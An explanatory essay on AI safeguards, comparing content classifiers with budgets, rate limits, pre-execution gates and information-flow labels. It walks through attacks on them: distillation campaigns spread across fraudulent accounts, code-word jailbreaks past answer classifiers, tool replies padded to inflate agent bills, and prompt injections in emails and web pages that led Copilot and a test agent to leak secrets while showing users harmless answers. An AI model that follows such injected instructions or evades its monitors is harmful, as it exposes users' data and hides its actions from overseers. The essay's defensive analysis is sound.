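# Content filters and consequence-based safeguards for AI harms that appear in effects, not in text

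## What filters, budgets, rate limits and monitors look at

Companies that run AI language models use two broad kinds of safeguard. A content filter allows or blocks a prompt or an answer based on its text. A consequence-based safeguard acts on what a system does or is about to do, such as spending money, moving data, changing records or affecting people. The text is enough to reveal many harms, such as when someone asks for a nerve agent recipe. Other harms leave no sign in any single message, such as when one company covertly copies another's model on a very large scale.

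Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an approximation of one of the prompts, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete reasoning. An honest customer might write the same prompt, and the company concedes that it "may seem benign on its own". Tens of thousands of variations, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability, revealed the campaigns. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven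 China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic had detected seven campaigns by September, including one of 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in calling this a harm. It also argues more broadly that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's protections, such as those against helping with biological weapons. Either way, none of these exchanges would have been worth blocking if it had been the only one.

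### Scores and thresholds

Most content filters are now classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into classes. The classifier gives each prompt or answer a score *s*, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the filter blocks any text with *s* ≥ *t*. A miss is a harmful text that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it blocks. Lowering *t* reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both unless every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one, and in subjects like chemistry or computer security the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap heavily.

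Someone has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind Anthropic's current filters, Sharma and colleagues (2025) first capped the extra false alarms at half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set looser caps on two other sets of prompts. They then tried combinations of thresholds for the prompt and answer classifiers, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) within those caps. On 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations, the finished filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

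Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a much more cautious setting. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them fires, a less capable model answers instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Many of those requests were harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers fire unless a request looks very clearly safe, even if it is probably benign. Even so, researchers at Amazon soon found a prompting technique that made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

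Besides moving the threshold, a developer can improve the classifier so that it separates the two groups further, which allows fewer false alarms without more misses. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate training data for its biology classifier, retrained the classifier, and cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the new classifier better distinguishes, for example, a question about lab results from one about virology. On misses, it says only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 85% came from better sorting and how much from a more permissive threshold. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin in cybersecurity, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

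Even tiny error rates matter at this scale. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a newer Anthropic filter silently alongside a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. To save compute, a very lightweight probe on the main model's internal activations checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Testers hired to break the filter found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, which is a strong result. But if ten in a million queries are harmful, a filter that flags 0.05% of the million raises 500 alarms, and at least 490 of them are false. A company can move the people behind those 490 queries to a weaker model without much damage, but it can't reasonably ban them. Such tests are also not a guarantee. Marinov and Fitzgerald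 (2026), in *Alignment*, lecture notes from an MIT course, set out a theorem on why input filters that use much less compute than the model they guard cannot in general provide one.

### Buckets and caps

A budget limits the total amount of a resource that a task or an account may use. The resource might be money, calls to a service, bits of data, or tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write and that companies charge for. A rate limit restricts how much of something may happen in a given time.

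The usual way to enforce a rate limit is the token-bucket algorithm, where "tokens" are permits, not fragments of words. Suppose a bucket holds at most 100 permits and gains 10 a minute. Each request uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, requests fail until another permit arrives, and when it is full, new permits are discarded. A customer who has been idle can therefore send 100 requests at once but must then slow to 10 a minute, for at most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in the first hour. In general, a bucket with capacity *C* and refill rate *r* allows at most *C* + *rT* requests in any stretch of *T* minutes. These settings limit the size of bursts and the long-run rate, but not the total number of requests. The same bucket allows 14,500 requests in the first day, and the total can keep growing after that.

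Rate limits cap the speed of use but not the total, so budgets are needed as well. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for its paying developers, describes both, and neither depends on the wording of requests. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can draw up to 100,000 output tokens a minute from Fable 5 and spend at most $500 in a calendar month. At the model's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, using the full rate costs $5 a minute for output alone, so the customer reaches the monthly cap within 100 minutes. With only the rate limit, the same customer could spend $216,000 in thirty days. Once spending reaches the cap, requests fail until the first of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit sooner.

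The effect of a limit depends on what it counts. Anthropic's limit on input tokens excludes cached text, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute who takes 80% of the input from the cache can process 10 million tokens a minute. The customer still pays a reduced price for the cached text, so it counts toward the spending cap.

A limit's effect also depends on whose usage it counts. Anthropic applies its limits to each customer organisation, and the distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each for the entire campaigns, which the bucket described above would allow in an hour. Some accounts were surely much busier, but any limit loose enough for an ordinary business would be unlikely to catch the typical account. Anthropic found that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent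 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look at more than prompts. They recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. They also want companies to share information with other model providers and cloud platforms, since a campaign that splits its traffic among several of them may look normal to each.

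### Agents, monitors and gates

A chatbot's answer usually does nothing until a person acts on it. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. In a tool call, the model writes a request to outside software, such as a search, an email or a database command. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next step. Effects can therefore accumulate long before anyone reads the transcript.

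Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because the model receives both the user's instructions and that material as text.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes. Its speed matters as well as its accuracy, and the time between the start of a harm and the alarm is called the detection delay. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) pairs fast classifiers with slower offline monitors that review interactions afterwards. The offline monitors can use more computing power and so perform better, but they run too late to stop the interaction under review. The report also lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the defences of the model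 itself. A monitor that looks far back needs stored records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic, partly to find attacks that "operate across many requests", and business customers gave up some privacy as a result.

A pre-execution gate is a runtime monitor that decides on each action before it takes effect. This removes the delay for any action that the gate recognises as harmful, but the agent has to wait for a verdict at every step. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a gate with three possible verdicts: execute the action, ask the user, or refuse. The gate is itself a small language model. It receives the user's task, any stored notes about the user's preferences, the steps so far and the proposed tool call, and it assigns a probability to each verdict. If refusal is the most probable, the gate refuses. Otherwise it compares the other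 two probabilities by computing

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask)),

and it lets the action run if *q* reaches a threshold that the operator has set. A hospital might set the threshold high and accept a stream of questions, while someone tidying private notes might set it low.

Like a content filter, a gate has to balance two kinds of error, and a poor one avoids one kind by making more of the other. Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose models as gates without special training. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly about only 3.7% of the actions it should have allowed, but it allowed more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

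Checks that look at actions rather than prose can also fail. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, connected a language model to a working business application and switched off some of the safety layers between the two. The application's own checks on permissions and workspaces stopped most of the bad actions but missed two, in which the model changed the wrong record. The user had permission to change that record and the command was correctly formed, so the application accepted it. Catching the mistake required asking the user which record they meant or having them confirm the change. The trial had only 25 tasks and Sohail and Haider were testing their own design, so its success rates deserve little weight, but the two failures still show that a permitted, correctly formed command can be one the user didn't want.

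### Text or effect, one message or a history

Discussions of these safeguards often run together two separate questions: what a check examines, and over what span.

| | One message or action | A history |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | A classifier scores a single prompt | A classifier scores an answer together with the conversation before it |
| **Effect** | A gate checks one payment or one deletion | A spending cap or rate limit adds up usage |

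A content filter can work much better when it examines a longer span of text. Anthropic's earlier filter scored answers in isolation, and attackers got past it by having the model use innocent-sounding code words that made sense only next to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single one that scores the prompt and then the answer, in the context of the conversation, as the model writes it. Serious breaches fell by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts. The new classifier still examines only the content of each conversation, so it would be no more likely to flag a data-analysis request if a million such requests arrived in separate conversations.

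A spending cap has the opposite limitation. It keeps only a running total of spending and doesn't examine any text, so it can't distinguish a schoolteacher from a ransomware author as long as both stay under the limit.

Some checks don't fit into a single row of the table. The gate that Chen and colleagues built receives a tool call as text but evaluates what the call will do. Anthropic caught the distillers partly through repetition in their prompts and partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Knowing which facts a check receives matters more than deciding which row it belongs in.

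Texts that are harmless in themselves can do harm because of their number, where they are sent, the setting they are used in, or who reads them. The data analyst prompt did its damage through number. A list of customers is routine in a report to the sales manager but a leak if sent to a stranger. The command that clears out a test database would be disastrous on the live one. A warm, agreeable reply that most people would soon forget may do real harm to someone who has come back for the same reassurance every night for a month.

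Anthropic has met this problem in its cybersecurity filters. Professional testers break into networks with the owners' consent, using the same methods as criminals. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Classifiers can't determine that from the wording of a request, since a criminal can claim to be a tester. Anthropic therefore had them block both groups until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

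## A tool reply that runs up an agent's bill

The owner of an agent pays for every token its tools send back, usually many times over. A language model has no memory between calls, so the program that runs the agent, called the host, builds a new prompt at every step. This prompt contains the user's task and everything that has happened since, including the full text of earlier tool replies. A search result that arrives at step 2 is in the prompt again at steps 3, 4 and 5, and the provider charges for it each time. Some providers store the history themselves but still charge for it.

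This is how agents normally work, and most long tasks would fail without it. It also lets an attacker cost a company money without stealing anything. Suppose the company's agent uses an outside document service, and the attacker gains control of what that service returns. The replies stay on topic and in the right format, but they are ten times as long as necessary and give the agent reasons to keep asking for more. The agent may well finish its task, but the company gets a much larger bill. Security researchers call this denial of wallet. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from earlier work on pay-as-you-go cloud computing.

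A content filter has little to go on here. Each reply is a somewhat long-winded document about the thing the agent asked for.

### Why the bill grows with the square of the steps

Let the first prompt have *P* tokens and every tool reply *T* tokens, and suppose the agent makes *N* calls to the model. The first call processes *P* tokens. The second processes the first prompt plus one reply, or *P* + *T*, the third processes *P* + 2*T*, and the *n*th processes *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*. Over the whole session that adds up to

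*N*·*P* + (0 + 1 + … + (*N* − 1))·*T* = *N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

input tokens. The formula leaves out the model's own words, which also pile up in the history. With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens, it gives these totals:

| | Replies of 500 tokens | Replies of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **20 calls** | 135,000 | 990,000 |
| **40 calls** | 470,000 | 3,980,000 |

Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total when replies are long. In the 20-call session with long replies, the model reads only 95,000 tokens of distinct tool output, but the company pays for each of them ten times on average. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, the session costs $4.95 instead of about 68 cents. A company whose agent handles a thousand such tasks a day would pay an extra $4,275 daily. The reduced price for cached text makes each repeat cheaper, but the repeats still add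 up in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism on a live model with a three-page document search. When they added 400 tokens of padding to the first reply only, each later call was about 400 tokens longer than in an ordinary session. With padding on every reply, the excess was 404 tokens at the second call, 812 at the third and 1,214 at the fourth, as the formula predicts. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared. The agent found the document every time. The test covered only eight sessions on one task, and the researchers discarded the token counts from two of them because the numbers jumped for no clear reason.

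### How large the losses were in tests

Their main experiment had 243 runs on six families of models. For each run, they divided the input tokens of the whole session by those of the first call, and the largest ratio was 14,293. This is less severe than it sounds, because honest sessions also have high ratios, with medians between 24 and 55 for five of the six families, and the ratio depends heavily on the length of the first prompt. In the 20-call example with long replies, the ratio is 495, but cutting the first prompt from 2,000 tokens to about 67 would raise it to 14,293 while slightly lowering the bill.

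Cost in dollars is a better guide. Among sessions with a list price, the most expensive attack cost $3.404 and the most expensive honest session cost $0.025. The average attack cost 82 cents, and 51 of 69 attacks cost more than 10 cents. The gap of more than a hundredfold is a rough estimate, because the comparison included only nine honest sessions and their task differed from that of the attacks. Losses varied a lot between models, largely because some agents gave up early. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, amplification correlated with the number of turns the agent continued for (0.79).

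An attacker can also inflate what the model writes, which usually costs more per token than what it reads. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Max Tokens* with six models and 464 queries from two public collections of tool-use tasks. They replaced each normal tool server with a malicious one that still eventually delivered the right result. Average output per query rose between 65-fold and 658-fold, in the most extreme case from 87 tokens to 57,255. The attack worked and the agent still completed the user's task correctly on 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and the collection. With the normal servers, the same agents completed the task on 84% to 100% of queries.

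The long sessions also took up so much memory on the shared graphics processors that other people's benign tasks on the same machines ran at about half their normal speed.

These experiments used a simulator with simple one-tool tasks, and the multiples are smaller in a more realistic setting. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) installed a malicious add-on in a full agent product, paid real bills for three commercial models, and measured 2 to 16 times the normal token use. Some of the agents found shortcuts through the extra work. A working agent's normal sessions also use many tokens already, because every call includes a long system prompt and descriptions of all its add-ons, so the same extra use is a smaller multiple. A company estimating its likely exposure should probably start from the *Clawdrain* range and treat the larger multiples as evidence that nothing in the model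 itself sets a low limit on the increase.

### Judges that look for the wrong thing

Zhou and colleagues also tried to detect their attack by its text. One filter used a language model to measure how improbable the queries and tool replies were, and the attack scored well below the alarm threshold. They then gave the full record of each session to two safety judges, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, and separately asked the agent's own model whether it should abort. Each of the three flagged the attack less than 3% of the time.

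The same monitors frequently flagged an older attack that wastes tokens by slipping irrelevant puzzles into the prompt, so they do catch some waste when it looks out of place. In the newer attack, the expensive steps look like a tedious but required part of the job. The two judges' makers trained them to recognise unsafe content, and a session in which an agent slowly and correctly looks up a weather forecast contains none, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the judges.

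Developers might improve the judge by telling it what each task normally costs and asking whether the session looks wasteful, but a system with the normal and current costs can compare them without a judge.

### Counting before the next call

This is why a budget can stop an attack that nobody has understood. An attacker can reword the replies or change their timing, but every version has to push up the amount of paid work, and the host can count that work before it makes another call. Zhang and colleagues built four such limits into the host and tested them at three levels of strictness. The middle level was:

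| What the host counts | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Growth of the prompt between calls | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth is over 2,000 |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in all |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against the limits, which stopped all 41 at every level of strictness. This is a fairly easy test because a recording can't adapt, so they also built sequences designed to stay under the growth limit. The other three limits caught these, and no sequence cost more than $0.105. That maximum is half a cent over the spending limit, which is checked against the total only after each call. In live sessions, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next paid call, and a provider rejected the other two because the requests were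 too large.

The growth limit provided most of the protection. Without it, five of the six kinds of attack ran for two to four more turns and cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them. The growth limit raised only two false alarms in 1,050 runs of benign tasks.

In the 20-call example, these settings limit the tokens an attack can use, but they also stop legitimate work. With replies of 5,000 tokens, the growth limit never triggers, since the prompt grows by only two and a half times its original size at each step. But the fifth prompt would have 22,000 tokens, which is over the limit for a single turn, so the session ends after 60,000 input tokens at most, instead of 990,000. With legitimate replies of 500 tokens, even the twentieth prompt would have only 11,500 tokens, but the limit of five tool turns in a row stops the agent at the sixth.

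Deleting old replies would avoid the repeated charges, but many tasks need the information in them. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and summarizing old replies on 12 tasks in which later steps depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. When the host deleted old replies, the agent completed 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider. When the host replaced them with short factual summaries, written by fixed rules without another model call, the agent completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. On a separate set of tasks that could still be completed after deletion, keeping the full text cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarizing it. These results seem to favor summarizing, but rules that keep the right facts are much easier to write for a known test than for real customers' requests.

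### What a cap leaves

Caps limit how much an attack can cost but don't prevent it. When Zhou and colleagues capped tokens and tool calls, the cost stayed within bounds, but the attack still succeeded on most models because sessions grew to fill the limits. Zhang and colleagues found that sessions without an attack cost 1.4 cents on average. With a cap of 10 cents per session, an attacker could make every session cost about seven times that without exceeding the cap.

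A company can lower the cap or add one for the whole account, such as the monthly limits Anthropic sets. But an attacker who uses up the account's allowance then shuts down the service for everyone, including customers whose tasks never touched the malicious tool. Whether that is better than an unlimited bill depends on the business, since a shop can do without its chatbot for an afternoon but a hospital probably can't do without its scheduling agent.

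Tight limits also cut off long, legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps that the agent could complete, and the fixed limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all of them at the sixth turn. They then changed this limit to apply only when the history was growing suspiciously. After the change, it interrupted none of the workflows, and the full set of limits still stopped all the recorded attacks. However, the spending limit still cut off seven workflows.

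In another trial, a fixed cap of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 honest workflows, each after it had passed nine of its ten milestones. The company would have paid for nearly all of the work and received nothing usable. An alternative scheme released more money, up to 16 cents, as the host confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones. The agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks under this scheme, against 13 under the fixed cap. However, it also had up to 60% more to spend, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the extra money from that of the milestones. A flat cap of 16 cents might have done just as well on honest tasks, but it would have let an attacker spend the extra six cents without reaching any milestones.

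Few of the tools that agents use have such limits. Zhang and colleagues audited the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. They found at least one of the four types of limit in 17 projects, a spending limit in only one, and all four in none. The other 82% of projects had none of the limits, but that doesn't mean 82% of agents are unprotected.

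The researchers argue that these limits belong in the host, and the audit covered tool servers and connecting code. They reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit, who closed the report on the grounds that the host application decides what goes back to the model.

### Budgets tied to verified progress

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer-grained budget, divided among subtasks. (The system is unrelated to the one Sohail and Haider tested under a similar title.) Before the task starts, the host loads a fixed plan of subtasks, and the agent can't add to it. Each subtask receives its token budget once, when the subtasks it depends on are complete. The host checks completion against the business records, for example whether the refund is in the database. The agent can't get more tokens by claiming progress, retrying, or starting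 the same subtask under a new name.

To set each budget, the host takes a high percentile of what subtasks needed in honest runs and corrects it upwards using held-out tasks. It then grants 2% more than the larger of this figure and the most the first request could cost.

The other important change is that the host reserves tokens before it spends them. Suppose a subtask has 50,000 tokens left, and the next request has a 30,000-token prompt and allows an answer of up to 16,000 tokens. The host sets aside all 46,000 before sending the request. If the answer has only 1,000 tokens, the host deducts 31,000 and returns 15,000 to the subtask. If the subtask had only 40,000 tokens left, the host wouldn't send the request.

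This gives a firm ceiling on the total, where the spending limit of Zhang and colleagues could overshoot by one call. At every moment,

total budget = tokens spent + tokens reserved + tokens still available.

A call can begin only if its reservation fits within the available budget, and it can't use more than its reservation. So the tokens spent can never exceed the total budget, whatever the tools return. The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the host, that every model call goes through it, and that the provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the maximum answer length. It covers only model tokens, so the host needs separate limits for tools that charge their own fees.

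When a subtask runs out of tokens, the host can draw on a recovery pool for a few more attempts. The pool holds 10% of the total budget and never refills. Before retrying, the host rebuilds the agent's prompt from facts it has verified, leaving out the suspect material. Across the three kinds of attack that Chen and colleagues tried, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with recovery and 21% to 31% without it.

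They ran the system on 127 simulated customer-service tasks and compared it with an agent that had the same plan but none of the new budgets. On honest tasks there was hardly any difference. With one of the two models, Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% and used almost the same number of tokens. The savings under the strongest version of each attack varied widely for that model:

| Attack | Tokens saved | Tasks completed with the defence | Without it |
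|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized reply | 76.9% | 3 points lower | |
| Padding that stays in the history | 22.5% | 43% | 57% |
| False errors that cause retries | 5.1% | 48% | 43% |

The defence works best against one huge reply, which quickly exceeds a budget. Small false errors add few tokens each, so there's less to save. Against persistent padding, the defence saved less than a quarter of the tokens, and the agent completed noticeably fewer tasks.

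The experiment doesn't show whether the full design beats a plain token cap combined with compressed history. The comparison agent had limits on steps and running time but no token budget, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from the more elaborate parts. The design also needs a plan that someone can write in advance and records that the host can check. Refunds and flight changes meet these requirements, but open-ended research mostly doesn't.

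### Guards that overspend

A language model that guards an agent by reviewing each action can itself be made to use too many tokens if it reasons at length. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, made guards built on eight models use 13 to 63 times their normal number of tokens. If the guard's reviews are capped, the system must either block or allow any action the guard hasn't finished checking. In a test with a shopping agent and a 30-second limit on each review, blocking these actions cut the number of completed tasks from five in ten to three. Allowing them let the agent submit a payment that no guard had finished checking.

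Simple counters don't have this problem, because they don't interpret the text. The four limits that Zhang and colleagues used took a median of 4.4 microseconds per decision in total. It makes sense to run counters first, and to count the guard's tokens against the agent's budget.

### Bills outside the laboratory

The best-documented recent case of a runaway agent involved no attacker. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges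 and disrupted live transactions.

The bill came to a little over $3 per call, nearly as much as the most expensive whole attack session in the denial-of-wallet study. Either of two limits would have reduced it without checking for empty values. A $500 cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or less than a minute at that pace. A rate limit of ten calls a minute would have held the bill to about $2,000 for the hour and given someone time to notice.

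The same caps can limit the damage from stolen access. Mandiant and Google's threat researchers have seen criminals run up more than $100,000 in one day on a victim's account (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*).

A spending cap may not stop the charges. Tom's Hardware reported on a Google Cloud customer named Davies, who received a bill of about $18,000 after an attacker used a forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests. Davies had set a budget of $7, but Google Cloud budgets only send alerts by default. The account also had a spending cap of $1,400. According to a summary of the story by Tech & Business, the account was upgraded when it crossed $1,000, which may be how the charges got past the cap. Davies took several days to reach a human in customer support and then arranged a meeting with Google managers. According to the same summary, Davies no longer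 has to pay.

Other customers replied to Davies's Reddit post with similar stories. One, from Japan, described a $44,000 bill that grew to $128,000 after they had paused the service. If that's accurate, either the pause didn't take effect or the provider's usage count lagged well behind actual use. In the second case, a spending cap that relied on the same count would also have taken effect late.

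## Company data leaving an office assistant in a web address

A spending cap works because an expensive attack has to use a lot of some resource. It wouldn't stop the theft of a password or the name of a takeover target, because either is only a few dozen characters long and fits easily into a web address.

In January 2025 the security research group Aim Labs found a way to do this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The group called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing a prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents as background. It then followed the hidden instructions and put confidential text into the address of an image in the answer. The employee's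 program tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer, so the employee didn't have to click anything.

To load an image, a program sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, and the server can record any text in that address. An attacker who controls the server has the data as soon as the request arrives, even if the image doesn't exist.

### Three safeguards that failed

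According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Copilot had three safeguards against this kind of leak. One filter checked incoming material for prompt injections, and another removed outside links from Copilot's answers. A content security policy limited the sites from which the answer window could load images, to keep it from contacting unknown servers. The EchoLeak attack got past all three, including the policy, which was a consequence-based safeguard because it restricted where requests could go rather than checking text as the filters did.

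Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring because a victim would have noticed a broken image at most. Aim Labs (2025) wrote that, as far as it knew, neither administrator settings nor user caution could have prevented the attack.

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a dozen other products had already had similar leaks, though in those the user usually had to click a link. Willison (2025) blames a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak. But an office assistant that can't read company files or incoming email is not much use, so most of the effort goes into limiting how it can send data out.

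Preventing such leaks has proved difficult. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal emails, login codes and company files after a single click (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). Microsoft patched it and rated it 10 out of 10 for severity (TechRadar, *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*). In August Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another chain of Copilot flaws, which Microsoft also patched (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

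On December 3, Cato AI Labs published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click, under the name ReLeak. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year on. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, the same team had found EchoLeak, and it concluded that "too little progress has been made". AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the data could leave: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran in a supposedly sealed environment. Microsoft fixed the flaws between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no case in which they were used against a real target.

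### The same words in two places

Suppose a company's board is considering a takeover, and a file in its private folder contains the line "Project Heron: offer $41 a share". The line belongs in that folder, but sending it to a stranger's server would be a serious leak. A content filter that blocked the line everywhere would stop the board from using its own assistant, and one that allowed it everywhere would permit the leak. A safeguard therefore has to check where the text is going and who is allowed to read it.

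A check on the assistant's visible answer has even less evidence to use, because the leak may not appear there. In February 2026, *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues) tested this by recording what an agent sent over the network. The researchers asked a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to summarize a web page. The agent's prompt contained a made-up secret, and the page contained instructions to send that secret to a server the researchers controlled. They varied where the instructions appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

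The server received data in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those, the agent gave the user a harmless summary with no sign of the leak. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

The researchers then tried several defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | What it acts on | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 |
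| Telling the model to ignore commands in web pages | Prompt | 20 |
| Marking web text as untrusted | Prompt | 30 |
| Both of these | Prompt | 17 |
| List of permitted sites | Network request | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | Network request | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | Text of the request | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | Text of the request | 0 |

The list of permitted sites is the most convincing of these. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the list stopped it every time without relying on the model's judgement. The block on suspicious addresses had an easier test, because the attacker's address contained "collect", one of the words it checks for.

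The results for the last two filters are hard to interpret. With the word filter on, the agent tried to send the secret in only 23% of runs, and with the randomness filter on, it never tried. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided text that would trigger the randomness filter. But it's unclear how a filter that checks finished requests would change what the model attempts, so these two zeros are weak evidence about the filters.

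The 88% isn't a reliable estimate for commercial products either, because the model was small, had the secret in plain view in its prompt, and had almost no other instructions. The more important finding is that someone reading only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks. That finding depends less on how often the attack works.

A list of permitted sites also has a weakness, because it controls only the first site that data reaches. Lan and colleagues note that real attackers can break into a trusted site or use one that forwards requests elsewhere. This test did not cover such attacks, since the attacker's server was clearly not on the list.

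### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older and more thorough approach. It labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks actions that would send the data somewhere its label forbids. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version for AI agents built at Microsoft.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to compare the takeover plan with her recent email. Each piece of data has a label showing who may read it and whether its source is trusted. The plan's label might be {Ana, Ben, Chen}, trusted. An email from a stranger would have the label {Ana, stranger}, untrusted.

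When the assistant combines data, FIDES combines the labels, so that only people allowed to read every source can read the result, and the result is trusted only if every source is. Text based on both the plan and the email is therefore labelled {Ana}, untrusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of the whole prompt, as if every part had influenced it.

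Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against rules that the operator has set. One typical rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only if

recipients ⊆ permitted readers,

which means that everyone who will receive the data must already have permission to read it. A request that carries the text about the plan to the stranger's server breaks both rules. The attacker can reword the email or encode the secret differently, but neither changes the labels. If the assistant had read only the stranger's email, the second rule would let it quote that email back to the stranger, who has seen it already.

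FIDES as described might still have missed EchoLeak. By default it checks tool calls and treats the answer to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, the data left because the user's program displayed an answer. Costa and colleagues say the same rules can apply to answers when necessary, but an operator would first have to realise that displaying an answer can send data out.

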